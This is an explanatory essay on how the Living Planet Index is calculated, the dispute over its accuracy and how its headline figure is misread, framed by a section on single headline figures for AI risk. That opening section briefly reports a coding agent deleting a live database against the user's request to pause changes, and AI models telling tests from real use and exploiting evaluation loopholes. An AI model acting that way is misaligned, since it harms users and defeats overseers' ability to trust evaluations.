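# A single headline number for AI risk, and what the Living Planet Index shows about it

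## What a headline figure is and how to judge one

The Living Planet Index tracks the average relative change in the size of monitored vertebrate populations since 1970. The Zoological Society of London manages it with the conservation organisation WWF, and the 2022 edition gave an average decline of 69 per cent. This figure is an average of percentage changes across populations, but many readers mistake it for the share of the world's animals that has disappeared. India Times reported an earlier edition's 68 per cent under the headline "In the last 50 years, Earth has lost 68% of wildlife". Our World in Data called that headline false in an article on the 69 per cent figure, which Transitmag republished as *Living Planet Index*.

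Campaigners and researchers now publish similar headline figures for the danger from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some give a chance of human extinction, others the minutes left before a symbolic midnight, and others a letter grade for each developer. Would one such figure inform the public and politicians more than it misleads them? Ecologists can count animals, but a figure for AI risk has less evidence behind it because the catastrophes it concerns have not happened.

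### Four kinds of figure

An indicator is a number that someone publishes repeatedly, by a stated method, to track something nobody can observe directly as a whole. A headline figure is the one number a publisher puts forward to stand for a whole report or danger. The Living Planet Index is an indicator, and 69 per cent was its headline figure in 2022. If a scientist announces a one in ten chance that AI will destroy humanity, without stating a method or promising to repeat the estimate, that number is a headline figure but not an indicator.

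Headline figures for large dangers come in four kinds, which go wrong in different ways. One kind is the measured average, which summarises observations, so anyone with the data can redo the arithmetic, dispute the sample and find mistakes. The Living Planet Index is an example. The time horizon published by the evaluation group METR also loosely belongs in this group, although it is a statistic fitted to AI models' results on timed tasks and not strictly an average.

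A probability expresses how likely someone thinks an event is, and a single outcome can hardly ever prove it wrong. If a forecaster gives rain a 10 per cent chance and it rains, she may still have been right. The usual check is calibration, which means collecting many forecasts made at 10 per cent and seeing whether about one in ten came true. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way. Readers can check the forecaster's record on other questions, but skill at predicting elections may or may not carry over to predicting extinction.

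A grade is a judgement against criteria, placed on an ordered scale. B is better than C, but the step from C to B may differ in size from the step from D to C, so anyone who averages grades is making an assumption about the gaps. A symbolic setting, such as a clock hand some minutes short of midnight, is a position its publisher chooses to express concern, and it does not measure any quantity. Readers can infer from a move towards midnight that the publisher is more worried, but they can learn very little from the size of the move, because nobody has defined how much danger a minute represents.

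Readers easily confuse measurements with guesses, because "ten per cent" looks the same in print whether it is a measured share of something or the median answer in a survey of guesses.

### Why the dangers of AI share no unit

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both everyday unreliability and loss of control, defined as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Those two are worth separating, which gives four categories: misuse, accidents, loss of control and slower social harm.

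Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report for the World Internet Conference, give examples that show how little these risks have in common. For misuse, they cite criminals who cloned the voices of senior US officials to get at accounts, information and money, and for accidents, a coding agent that deleted a company's live database in July 2025 after the user had asked it to pause changes. The social harms are harder to establish. The Bank of Korea found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of those jobs in industries highly exposed to AI, but it could not isolate AI's own effect. In a mathematics experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, those who lost access to an answer-giving AI tutor scored about 17 per cent lower in examinations than students who had never used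 one. Stolen money, a deleted database, lost jobs and lower marks cannot be meaningfully added together, and including loss of control would mean also adding the probability of an unprecedented event.

The evidence is also uneven. Fraud and cyberattacks have many recorded incidents, but for catastrophic risks Qiao and colleagues rely mainly on tests of what models can do and on expert judgement. They describe evidence and severity separately for each kind of risk, in words, and set no numerical thresholds when they rank priorities.

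The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards in the media held about 2,700 records for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025 and more than that for the first eight months of 2026. This total could be used as a headline figure, but Qiao and colleagues warn that more records do not mean an equal rise in actual incidents, because press coverage and collection methods change. A plain count also gives one deepfake scam the same weight as a failure in a hospital.

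The sociologists Espeland and Stevens (1998), in *Commensuration as a Social Process*, define commensuration as the comparison of different entities according to a common metric, and analyse it as a mode of power. Whoever picks the metric decides what counts as more and what counts as nothing. Suppose someone measures every AI danger in expected deaths. The Korean jobs and the examination marks would then count for zero. A one in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people would count as eight million expected deaths, and a one in 10,000 chance as 800,000. No evidence now available could distinguish between those two probabilities, yet the choice between them would change the total by more than all the recorded harms combined.

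Refusing to compare risks also has a drawback, because governments have limited staff and money and must choose what to do first, with or without a common unit. Qiao and colleagues partly solve this without one by sorting situations by urgency and possible consequences. Fast-spreading harms with local effects need quick containment, gradual ones need long monitoring, and irreversible ones need tests before release, so a single score would merge cases that need different remedies.

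Publishing a number also changes behaviour. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* quotes Marilyn Strathern's familiar 1997 wording of the law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A school judged on its exam results will drill pupils in past papers. The results then rise but become a worse measure of what the pupils know.

Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, found that it had become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A reassuring test score could therefore hide a dangerous capability.

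### What published ratings have done to policy

Crude figures can still be useful. The best evidence for this is *Politics by Number* (2015), in which the political scientists Kelley and Simmons studied the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking. Since 2001 the department has placed countries in tiers, from Tier 1 (best) to Tier 3 (worst), and in 2004 it added a "watch list" just above Tier 3. Kelley and Simmons asked whether a rating made a government more likely to pass a full criminal ban on trafficking. They used data for 2000 to 2011 to model how ratings and other factors changed the chance that a country without such a ban would pass one in a given year.

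Countries in the report were about 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to legislate in any year as countries outside it. Countries with harsher ratings were more likely to act. Compared with unrated countries, those in Tier 3 were seven to eight times as likely to do so, and those on the watch list nearly five times. Even Tier 1 countries were about three times as likely, perhaps because they wanted to keep their standing. A first demotion to the watch list or below doubled the chance of a law by the third year. American aid by itself seemed to make little difference.

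Kelley and Simmons checked whether the State Department had simply been rating countries that were about to legislate anyway, and found almost no sign of it. Rated countries tended to have worse trafficking problems, and those with poor ratings tended to have weaker civil liberties and more corruption, which should have made a new law less likely. Kelley and Simmons still say that their statistics cannot definitively establish causation, and they call the tier system "hardly scientific". The outcome they measured was also the passage of a law, which does not show whether fewer people were trafficked afterwards, because governments find it easier to pass a law than to enforce it.

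Kelley and Simmons suggest that their theory may hold for other ratings, including the World Bank's ranking of countries by ease of doing business. That ranking, published in the annual report *Doing Business*, was influential, which gave people a reason to tamper with it. It was also a large-scale example of commensuration, since it combined measures such as the time needed to start a company, the legal rights of creditors and the burden of paying taxes into one score and one rank for each country.

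The Bank's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out what had gone wrong. In *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) describe how in October 2017 the finished tables put China 85th, down seven places, while the Bank was seeking more capital from its member countries. Aides to the Bank's president had staff test the effect of adding Hong Kong's data, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled that out on political grounds. Counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai did not work either, because the same rule would have raised other countries. A small group then looked for entries open to "reasonable question" and changed three of them. China's score rose by nearly a point, which put it 78th, the same rank as the year before. Georgieva rejects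 the findings about her role in a statement quoted in *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*.

A difference of less than one point in the score became seven places in the ranking, so the rank magnified a gap that few people would have noticed in the score. People usually apply Goodhart's law to those being measured, but here the pressure reached those doing the measuring. The Bank had a further conflict of interest. Machen and colleagues note that it sold advisory services to governments whose countries it ranked, and some of those services were aimed at the conditions underlying the ranking's indicators.

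Staff reported the irregularities internally in June 2020. BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reports that the Bank's review put China back at 85th. The Bank also published corrected historical data, but by then the false rank had stood for three years. The World Bank (2021) still discontinued the report on 16 September 2021, in a statement that opened with the need for trust in its research.

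Some critics thought even the honest rankings did harm. The Oakland Institute's *A Landmark Victory* (2021) argues that the report pushed governments to dismantle labour, social and environmental protections to attract investors. The campaigners behind it had fought the ranking for years and are not neutral, but their complaint exposes a gap in the case for ratings, because evidence that a figure influences governments does not show that the influence is good.

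The Bank's replacement, Business Ready, scores countries separately on regulation, public services and efficiency. David Lawder of Reuters wrote that the three categories were designed to avoid the old problems. Site Selection's *New World Bank Business Ready Rankings Offer a More Transparent Version* reports that the first edition, in 2024, had no composite score or overall ranking. People still wanted a single rank. In January 2026 the head of the Philippines' anti-red-tape agency announced that his country had come 53rd out of 101, according to The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026).

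### Five questions for any figure

These cases suggest five things to ask of a headline figure, whether it concerns wildlife or AI.

1. What does the number measure? The answer should name a quantity, a method and a period. A trafficking tier measures the State Department's opinion of a government's efforts. It does not measure how many victims there are.

2. What do readers think it measures? Headlines, speeches and surveys of readers supply the evidence. A figure can be free of error and still fail badly here, as the wildlife headlines show.

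3. Does it move when the danger moves? Failure can run in both directions. A count of incidents may climb because a monitor has added news sources, and a test result may stay flat because models have learned to recognise the test.

4. What decision does it support? The trafficking ratings named a government, and that government could pass a law before the next report. A 10 per cent chance of extinction names nobody. People could cite it for a ban, for more research money or for giving up, and the number itself would not help anyone choose among them.

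5. Can anyone correct an error? The World Bank could, late, because it had kept the underlying entries and could restore them. With a personal probability or a clock setting it is hard to say what an error would even be. Its publisher can change the figure, but outsiders have no way to show that the old one was wrong.

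## How the Living Planet Index is calculated, and the dispute over its accuracy

Researchers at the Zoological Society of London turn tens of thousands of wildlife records into one percentage in 15 steps. Most of the steps are routine, but a few involve choices that can change the result by tens of percentage points, and ecologists disagree about whether the researchers have chosen well.

### From wildlife records to an index

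The index is calculated from records of animal populations. A population here means the animals of one species monitored in one place, so black rhinos in Tanzania are one population and black rhinos in Botswana are another. *LPR 2024 Technical Supplement* (Deinet, Marconi and colleagues, 2024), the society's guide to its method, explains that a record can be a head count, a density or a number of nests, because the index uses only relative change. A population needs records from only two different years to qualify.

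McRae, Marconi and colleagues, who maintain the index, list all 15 steps of the calculation in *Maximising time-series inclusion reduces geographic and taxonomic biases*. They first remove duplicate records, which would count the same animals twice, and records of species living outside their native range. They also remove any population that noticeably shifts a regional or global trend by itself.

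The method uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so if a record contains a zero, the researchers add 1 per cent of the record's mean to every value in it. For a population that stood at 50 for years and then vanished, the adjusted values fall from about 50.5 to 0.5, roughly a hundredfold fall. If the researchers added 0.1 per cent instead, the same disappearance would count as roughly a thousandfold fall.

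They then fill the gaps between counts. For a record with six or more counts, they usually fit a smooth curve with a generalised additive model, which takes the curve's shape from the data. For shorter records, and where the curve fits badly, they assume a constant rate of change from one count to the next. They don't extend a record beyond its first and last counts, so a population monitored from 1990 to 2000 affects the index only in those years.

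For each population and each year, the researchers now calculate the yearly change on a logarithmic scale:

dₜ = log₁₀(Nₜ / Nₜ₋₁)

Here Nₜ is the size of the population in year t. A population that doubles scores +0.301 and one that halves scores −0.301, so the two cancel out. The researchers limit yearly values to between −1 (a tenfold fall) and +1 (a tenfold rise).

They average these values across the populations of each species, and then across the species in each of 57 groups. Each group is a type of animal in a particular habitat and region, such as the land birds of North America. Averaging logarithms is the same as taking the geometric mean of the underlying ratios, which means multiplying n ratios together and taking the nth root.

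Each of the 57 groups has a weight based on how many known species it contains, because the available records come disproportionately from temperate regions and from birds and mammals. On land in the Neotropics, which cover most of Latin America, reptiles and amphibians have 48 per cent of the weight and mammals 13 per cent. Regions with more species also count for more. At the last stage, land, fresh water and sea each count for a third of the index.

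These weights have a large effect. *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index* (McRae, Deinet and Freeman, 2017) calculated a decline from 1970 to 2012 of 58 per cent with the weights and 20 per cent without them. On land, the weights changed the result from a 15 per cent increase to a 38 per cent decline.

The researchers set the index at 1 in 1970 and calculate each later value from the one before:

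Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁ × 10^Dₜ

Dₜ is the weighted average of all the yearly changes. An index of 0.27 means an average decline of 73 per cent. Because each year's index is calculated from the previous year's, a sharp fall in 1975 lowers the index in every later year. To show the uncertainty, the researchers redraw the species at random 10,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the results. In the 2024 edition, that range was a decline of 67 to 78 per cent.

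### Two rhino populations, three percentages

Our World in Data's explainer on the index illustrates the averaging with real counts of black rhinos.

| | 1980 | 2017 | Change | 2017 as a ratio of 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 3,795 | 160 | −96% | 0.042 |
| Botswana | 30 | 50 | +67% | 1.667 |
| Both together | 3,825 | 210 | −95% | 0.055 |

The bottom row shows the total loss, which was 3,615 rhinos across the two countries, or 95 per cent.

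The arithmetic mean of the two percentage changes is a fall of only 15 per cent, because Botswana's gain of 67 per cent offsets most of Tanzania's loss of 96 per cent. The explainer uses this figure for most of its discussion because it is easier to follow, but the Living Planet Index does not use an arithmetic mean.

The index uses the geometric mean. The square root of 0.042 × 1.667 is about 0.265, which is a fall of 73.5 per cent. (The explainer gives 74 per cent because it starts from rounded figures. The closeness to the global headline figure is a coincidence.)

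Calculating year by year gives the same result. Each country has only two counts, so the method assumes a constant rate of change between them: Tanzania's population shrinks by 8.2 per cent a year and Botswana's grows by 1.4 per cent. The geometric average of these rates is a fall of 3.5 per cent a year, which compounds to a fall of 73.5 per cent over 37 years.

Neither average describes what happened in either country, and both give Botswana's 30 rhinos the same weight as Tanzania's 3,795. One clear advantage of the geometric mean is that it shows no change when one population doubles and another halves, whereas the arithmetic mean shows a rise of 25 per cent. McRae, Cornford and colleagues (2025), in *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool*, also value its sensitivity, because populations shrink before species die out and an index that reacts early can serve as a warning.

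### How 73 per cent fits with half the populations holding steady or growing

WWF published the latest figures in October 2026 in its *Living Planet Report 2026*. They cover 35,803 populations of 5,790 species and show an average decline of 73 per cent between 1970 and 2022. Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, points out that only 50 per cent of those populations were falling, while 43 per cent were rising and 7 per cent were stable.

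These figures are compatible because a tally of rising and falling populations doesn't measure how far each one moved. If, in an invented example, 43 of 100 equally weighted populations double, 7 stay level and 50 shrink by 96 per cent, the geometric mean change is a fall of 73 per cent. The real data show a similar pattern. Our World in Data's explainer notes that the declines tend to be much larger than the increases, and that many of the declines are in heavily weighted groups such as Latin American reptiles and amphibians.

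The length of the records also matters. Very few go back to 1970, and the tally classifies each population by its change over the years its record covers. The index joins these overlapping records into one long chain. An average fall of about 2.5 per cent a year produces a 73 per cent decline over 52 years, but a population that shrinks at that rate for ten years loses only 22 per cent. In principle, the index could show a 73 per cent decline even if no monitored population had fallen that far.

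The final averaging step is easy to check. *报告：全球野生动物种群规模52年间锐减73%* (王, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, gives average declines of 85 per cent in fresh water, 69 per cent on land and 59 per cent at sea. The three indices are therefore at 15, 31 and 41 per cent of their 1970 level. Their geometric mean is 27 per cent, hence the headline decline of 73 per cent.

### Do a few collapsing populations drive the decline?

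A geometric mean is very sensitive to steep falls. If nine populations out of ten stay level and the tenth loses 99 per cent of its animals, the geometric mean falls by 37 per cent. A large average decline could therefore come from widespread losses or from a few collapses.

In 2020 Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues, in *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines*, tested whether the decline was widespread or concentrated in a small number of populations. Their team included Robin Freeman, one of the researchers who maintain the index. The 14,700 populations they took from its database showed an average decline of more than 50 per cent. When they removed the 354 populations with the steepest declines, or 2.4 per cent of the total, the average changed to slight growth. When they instead removed the same share of the fastest-growing populations, the decline deepened to 71 per cent.

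Removing only the worst cases will improve any average, so this test alone is weaker evidence than it seems. Leung and colleagues also used a statistical model to search each of the 57 groups for unusual clusters of extreme decline or growth. They found clusters of extreme decline in 16 groups. These clusters contained about 1 per cent of all populations, which were shrinking by around 98 per cent a year. Clusters of extreme growth contained another 0.4 per cent. The remaining 98.6 per cent of populations had almost no overall trend, with a loss of about 1.7 per cent over 50 years.

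That average still hid serious losses. In the Indo-Pacific, land birds, freshwater birds and freshwater mammals were declining broadly, and seven other groups seemed to be declining strongly, though the evidence for these was less certain. Leung and colleagues wanted conservationists to focus on such groups.

Other ecologists objected. *Do not downplay biodiversity loss* (Loreau, Cardinale and colleagues, 2022) argued that the same approach would fail to detect global warming in temperature data, or known continent-wide trends in bird numbers. If so, the model's failure to find a general decline is weak evidence that there isn't one. *Emphasizing declining populations in the Living Planet Report* (Murali, de Oliveira Caetano and colleagues, 2022) also challenged the finding.

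The index's researchers now test for the effect of outliers in every edition by removing the populations with the most extreme declines and increases. In 2026, removing the most extreme 2.5 or 5 per cent changed the result by only a few percentage points, and removing the most extreme 10 per cent reduced the decline from 73 to 64 per cent. Extreme populations therefore account for some of the decline, but most of it remains when both kinds are removed.

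Leung and colleagues also found that the extreme clusters lay almost entirely in records with few counts. Excluding records with fewer than ten counts eliminated all but two clusters, but it also removed 52 per cent of the data. Short records affect the index more than outliers do. In the 2026 tests, dropping records that spanned less than three, five or ten years reduced the calculated decline by 24 to 34 percentage points. With the ten-year minimum, the average decline was about 40 per cent.

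### Can random ups and downs lower the index?

Wild populations fluctuate even when nothing is wrong. *Accounting for random population fluctuations in the Living Planet Index*, which introduces a 2021 study by Buschke and colleagues, puts the average fluctuation at about 2.5 per cent a year. They simulated populations that were equally likely to gain or lose a given number of animals. The index fell even though the average population size stayed level.

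Suppose there are two populations of 100 animals, and one gains 20 while the other loses 20. The total is still 200, but the geometric mean of 1.2 and 0.8 is 0.98, so the index drops by 2 per cent. Buschke and colleagues found a second problem in the fitted curves, which are least accurate at the ends of a record. They estimated that this error alone produced a false decline of about 9.6 per cent.

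Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch sharply criticise the index in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index* (2024), but they defend it against the first of these charges. They simulated 500 populations of 50 animals over 50 years, with several kinds of random change. The index stayed level when populations fluctuated around a fixed size, and when proportional gains and losses were equally likely, so that doubling was as common as halving. It fell when gains and losses were equal in numbers of animals and the populations' sizes drifted apart. The researchers argue that it should fall in that case, because many populations are becoming rare and all of them would eventually die out.

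The disagreement is about which kind of fluctuation is common in nature. Animals breed and die in proportion to their numbers, which favours Toszogyova and colleagues' view that population change is mostly proportional. But counting errors behave differently, and the same researchers think these errors do bias the index when a record is short.

### Zeros, short records and one viper population

Toszogyova and colleagues use a stable population of three animals to illustrate the problem. One survey counts three and then five, and another counts three and then one. Both errors are two animals, but the first multiplies the count by 1.67 and the second divides it by three. The geometric mean of these changes is 0.75, so the index records a 25 per cent decline in a population that hasn't changed. In a long record, the fitted curve would smooth out such errors, but records with fewer than six counts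 aren't smoothed. When Toszogyova and colleagues removed all the records with only two counts, the decline in the index shrank by about 14 percentage points.

Their strongest objection is to how the index handles zeros. Few people start monitoring a place where a species is absent, so zeros come at the end of a record more often than at the beginning. Each final zero enters the index as an enormous fall, and the size of that fall depends on the arbitrary 1 per cent. When Toszogyova and colleagues removed the zeros, the final value of the index rose from 32.7 to 51.9, with 1970 set at 100. The value for land rose from 36.8 to 70.6, while the value for the sea hardly changed.

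They don't deny that many zeros are real, but they argue that the index measures growth rates, and a population that doesn't exist has no growth rate. They would study extinction and colonisation separately.

They also found that, for 1974 to 1977, a single declining population of vipers represented all the reptiles and amphibians of the Palearctic, the region covering Europe and northern Asia. Because of the chaining, those four counts affected every later year. Without them, the region's land index ended at 1.72 instead of 0.83, a large increase instead of a decline. Removing them changed the world's land index by only about 3 per cent.

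### The reply from the researchers behind the index

McRae, Marconi and colleagues replied in February 2025. They had a good answer about the vipers, since the published index no longer included that population. They later said it was excluded in 2020, but the critics maintain that this happened only after they had released a draft of their own paper. More broadly, the critics worry that other small groups still depend on one or two early records.

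McRae and colleagues started the index in different years to test whether poor data from the 1970s explained the decline. The average yearly decline was 2.5 per cent from 1970, 2.7 per cent from 1980, 2.8 per cent from 1990 and 2.5 per cent from 2000, so the poor early data can't explain the trend. But the test doesn't settle the argument about zeros and short records, because both also occur in later decades.

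They also accused the critics of leaving out parts of the published method. Toszogyova and colleagues had kept duplicate records and switched off the tenfold cap on yearly changes. When they removed a zero from the middle of a record, they also split the record in two, which created more short records for their next filter to discard. McRae and colleagues repeated the analysis on nearly the same public data, with and without these departures from the method.

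| Version of the index | Average decline, 1970 to 2016 |
|---|---|
| Published method | 63% |
| Critics' method: zeros removed and records split | 36% |
| Critics' method, keeping only records with five or more counts | 16% |
| As above, with the cap restored and duplicates removed | 28% |
| As above, without splitting records | 29% |

The omissions exaggerated the critics' result, but the last row supports much of their case. Even with every correction McRae and colleagues asked for, removing zeros and sparse records cut the decline by more than half.

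The cap is also a weaker defence than it may appear, because it applies to each year separately. McRae and colleagues say that it limits the effect of a zero to a tenfold change, rather than the hundredfold change the critics described. But if five years pass between the last sighting and the zero, the method spreads the hundredfold fall over five yearly falls of about 60 per cent. None of these is large enough to reach the cap, so the full hundredfold fall stays in the calculation.

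McRae and colleagues have a better argument about the data the critics excluded. The stricter rules removed 18 per cent of land populations in the Palearctic but 79 per cent in the Neotropics, leaving only 172 of 811. The Neotropics carry the most weight in the land index, so those 172 populations would strongly influence the result. Excluding records with only two counts would also remove a savanna raptor study's evidence of decline in 42 African bird species. Short records are common where monitoring is poor, and wildlife may well be doing worst in the same places. If so, a filter meant to remove measurement error would also remove real declines.

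Toszogyova and colleagues had argued that weighting deals with most of this imbalance. But giving an underrepresented region more influence on the average doesn't supply the missing information about that region.

In their *Reply to* McRae and colleagues, Storch, Smyčka and Toszogyova accept that any index requires subjective decisions, but object that the main ones here all make the decline larger. These are keeping sparse records, giving extra weight to poorly covered regions and treating zeros as steep falls. They write that such choices might suit an index whose only purpose was "to alarm the public", but not one meant to give a balanced picture.

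This is a fair warning, although it doesn't show that any particular choice is wrong. If tropical wildlife is declining faster, giving the tropics their proper weight should lower the index. At least one of the researchers' choices had the opposite effect, since excluding the vipers raised the Palearctic index.

### New work in 2026

In March 2026 McRae and colleagues revised their reply and retitled it *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation*. In the first version they had called the critics' conclusions "not substantiated". They now confirm that removing zeros reduces the decline in the index, and conclude that the effect on its accuracy is hard to judge because there is no independent benchmark. They are keeping their original rules on which data to include while they test alternatives.

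A later simulation gave the critics further support. Cruz-Rodríguez, Mével and colleagues worked with several of the researchers who maintain the index, including McRae, Marconi and Freeman, on *Assessing the sensitivity and robustness of the Living Planet Index*. They simulated 50,000 stable populations, then added the defects of the real database. But gaps in the data did little to distort the index, which followed the right trend even when the team randomly deleted 80 per cent of the values from simulated populations with a known decline.

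By contrast, when the team put zeros into the stable populations at the same positions as in the real database, the index began to decline after 1980. It fell sharply after 2005 and partly recovered after 2011. When the team shuffled the zeros within each record, the trend became unpredictable.

The simulation used an unweighted index and treated every population as a separate species, so it doesn't show how much of the 73 per cent decline comes from zeros. It also doesn't show that the decline is false, because a wildlife index should fall if the zeros mark real local extinctions. Cruz-Rodríguez and colleagues want researchers to establish which zeros are true absences and which were recorded because surveys missed animals that were there. They also report that the index still falls when zeros are treated as missing values.

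Canada shows how much the answer depends on data quality. Monitoring there covers more than half of native vertebrate species, and researchers could inspect each record closely. They judged that the zeros were probably missed observations and treated them as missing, which made almost no difference to the national index. In *Navigating methodological decisions*, Currie and colleagues compared many options for the Canadian index and found no clear consensus on how to handle zeros, short records, outliers, weights or the starting year.

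### What the two sides still dispute

The deepest disagreement is over how to treat zeros. Storch and colleagues argue that an index of growth rates should exclude every zero, even when the population really did go extinct. McRae and colleagues answer that an index of wildlife decline can't ignore populations that have disappeared. Better records of why an observer recorded a zero would help, but they wouldn't settle the argument, because it is about what the index should measure.

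Each side in the dispute over short records can point to a real bias in the other's approach. Including these records lets in counting errors that tend to lower the index, while removing them leaves it dominated by the well-monitored countries of the north.

Nobody knows whether the true decline is larger or smaller than the published one. The database combines studies done for many different purposes. It contains many sites in protected areas, where wildlife may be faring better than elsewhere, and it misses populations that vanished before anyone counted them, so the index could understate the decline. But ecologists may also prefer to study species already in trouble, and they tend to overlook recently established populations, which could make the decline look worse than it is. Storch and colleagues say they can't show that the real decline is milder than the index suggests.

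Outsiders can check most of the work because the society publishes its code and most of its data, though about 5,000 of the 34,836 records in the 2024 edition were confidential. Toszogyova and colleagues found small errors in the code and published a corrected version. The errors had a negligible effect on the global result.

The published margin of error does not cover most of this dispute. The range of 67 to 78 per cent in the 2024 edition shows how much the result varies with the species sampled. It does not include uncertainty about the treatment of zeros, the rules on short records or the weights. Changing only the minimum length of a record to ten years moves the 2026 figure from 73 to about 40 per cent, a shift about three times the width of the 2024 range.

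## How the 69 per cent figure was misread, and what it did in policy

WWF publishes its Living Planet Report every two years, each time with a newly calculated figure from the index. The average decline was 52 per cent in the 2014 edition and 58 per cent in 2016. Each of the next five editions had more data than the one before.

| Edition | Period | Average decline | Populations | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
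| 2018 | 1970–2014 | 60% | about 16,700 | 4,005 |
| 2020 | 1970–2016 | 68% | almost 21,000 | 4,392 |
| 2022 | 1970–2018 | 69% | 31,821 | 5,230 |
| 2024 | 1970–2020 | 73% | 34,836 | 5,495 |
| 2026 | 1970–2022 | 73% | 35,803 | 5,790 |

Journalists, and sometimes WWF's own staff, have restated these averages as something else.

### Animals lost, species lost and species in decline

Many people read the figure as the percentage of animals that have disappeared. When the 2018 edition came out, The Guardian tweeted that humanity had wiped out "60% of animals since 1970", one of several tweets collected by Skeptical Science. *Since 1970, Humans have Wiped out 60% of Animals with a Backbone* (Hood, 2018), written for the news agency AFP, and *Humanity Has Wiped Out 60% of Global Wildlife* (Corbett, 2018), in Fortune, made the same mistake. Smithsonian magazine titled a 2020 article *Humans Wiped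 Out Two-Thirds of the World’s Wildlife in 50 Years*, although the article itself included the word "average".

Our World in Data's explainer quotes a Guardian headline that uses "animal populations" instead of "animals". This wording is also wrong, because a population that has shrunk by 60 per cent still exists.

Brown (2018), in *Widely misinterpreted report still shows catastrophic animal decline*, explained the error to National Geographic's readers with three invented populations. Fifty tigers fall to 5, 200 falcons to 40 and 10,000 squirrels to 9,000. The average decline is 60 per cent, but only 12 per cent of the animals are lost. Brown used a simple average; the index uses a geometric mean, which would give 74 per cent. The black rhino populations of Tanzania and Botswana give almost the same figure, though 95 per cent of those animals disappeared. A decline of about 74 per cent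 by the index's method can therefore mean losing 12 per cent of the animals or 95 per cent.

Another misreading is that the species have died out. Nature World News (2022) titled a story on the 69 per cent figure as if people had wiped out 70 per cent of animal species, though its first sentence correctly described an average decline in populations. Tired Earth's *60% of world's wildlife has been wiped out since 1970* (2018) quotes James Snider, a vice-president of WWF-Canada, on "a loss of nearly two-thirds, on average, of our wild species". He went on to warn that species were likely to go extinct, so he can't have meant that most already had, but a listener could easily have understood it that way.

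Some headlines suggest that the figure is the share of species in decline. Readers could take The Ethicalist's *WWF Report Highlights Devastating 69% Global Species Decline* that way, or as a fall in the number of species. The index measures neither, and only half of the monitored populations were declining. Skeptical Science, while correcting others, praised TIME for the accuracy of a tweet that human activity had reduced "species counts by an average of 60%", but a species count usually means the number of species in a place.

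In 2016 news outlets also presented the figure as a forecast. National Geographic asked in a headline whether the world would lose two-thirds of its wild animals by 2020, and The Guardian and CNN ran similar headlines. A tweet revived the claim in March 2019, after National Geographic had published Brown's correction of the 2018 coverage. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction traced the claim to the 2016 articles.

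### Why 69 to 73 per cent was not two years' loss

A less obvious mistake is to compare one edition with the next. Nature World News set the 69 per cent beside the earlier 68 and 60 per cent as if the figures were directly comparable. When the figure reached 73 per cent in 2024, AFP reported "accelerating declines across the globe" in a story that the South African broadcaster eNCA ran under the headline *Wildlife populations plunge 73% since 1970*. In the same story, AFP correctly explained that the index does not track individual animal numbers.

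If the two figures were comparable, the loss would be much worse than four per cent. A decline of 69 per cent leaves the index at 31 per cent of its 1970 level, and a decline of 73 per cent leaves it at 27. That would be a loss of 13 per cent in two years, compared with about 5 per cent at the long-run rate of 2.5 per cent a year. In Europe and Central Asia, where the decline went from 18 to 35 per cent, the loss would be about a fifth. The global figure stayed at 73 per cent in 2026, which by the same reasoning would suggest that the decline had then stopped.

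Almost none of the change happened in those two years, according to Our World in Data's *The 2024 Living Planet Index reports a 73% average decline* (2024). The researchers recalculate the trend line back to 1970 for each edition, and in 2024 the whole line moved. They added about 3,000 populations, and the African part of the database grew by 45 per cent, with many of the new populations in decline. They also removed non-native species, which explains much of the global change and most of the change in Europe and Central Asia. When those species were put back, the result was closer to the trend in earlier reports.

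A regional figure can also change without changing the headline number. Ritchie notes that the 2026 edition has 14 per cent more African populations and 38 per cent more African species than the previous one. Africa's average decline went from 76 to 80 per cent between the two editions, while the global figure stayed the same.

### What WWF told journalists

WWF usually included the word "average". Its press release *Living Planet Report 2018, Wales* (2018) put the fall in population sizes at "an average of 60 percent", and WWF's *68% Average Decline in Species Population Sizes Since 1970* (2020) had the word in its title. In its American press release for the next edition, WWF (2022) announced a "devastating 69% drop on average" in monitored populations. But it did not explain what an average decline leaves out, and in a bullet point it described Latin American populations as "plummeting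 at a staggering rate of 94%", although 94% was the average decline over 48 years rather than a rate.

WWF's launch tweet also included "on average". Common Dreams (2022) quoted the tweet next to a correction by Benji Jones of Vox, who explained that the figure did not mean there were two-thirds fewer animals than 50 years ago.

The full explanation was in a separate technical report, *A Deep Dive into the Living Planet Index* (Westveer, Freeman and colleagues, 2022). It has a chapter on interpreting the index correctly, with a section on why nobody should compare editions, and it reports that about half of the populations were stable or increasing. Less helpfully, it compares the index to gross domestic product and to the R-number, the average number of people each infected person infects. The R-number is a reasonable comparison because it is an average, but gross domestic product is a total,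 so comparing the index to it encourages people to read the index as a total too.

WWF's spokespeople could be more misleading than its press releases. ZME Science (2018) quoted Mike Barrett, then WWF's executive director of science and conservation, as saying that a 60 per cent decline in humans would mean emptying the Americas, Africa, Europe, China and Oceania. "That is the scale of what we have done," he added. His comparison treats an average as a count of individuals lost. Four years later, Nature World News made a nearly identical comparison for the 69 per cent figure and attributed it to the research.

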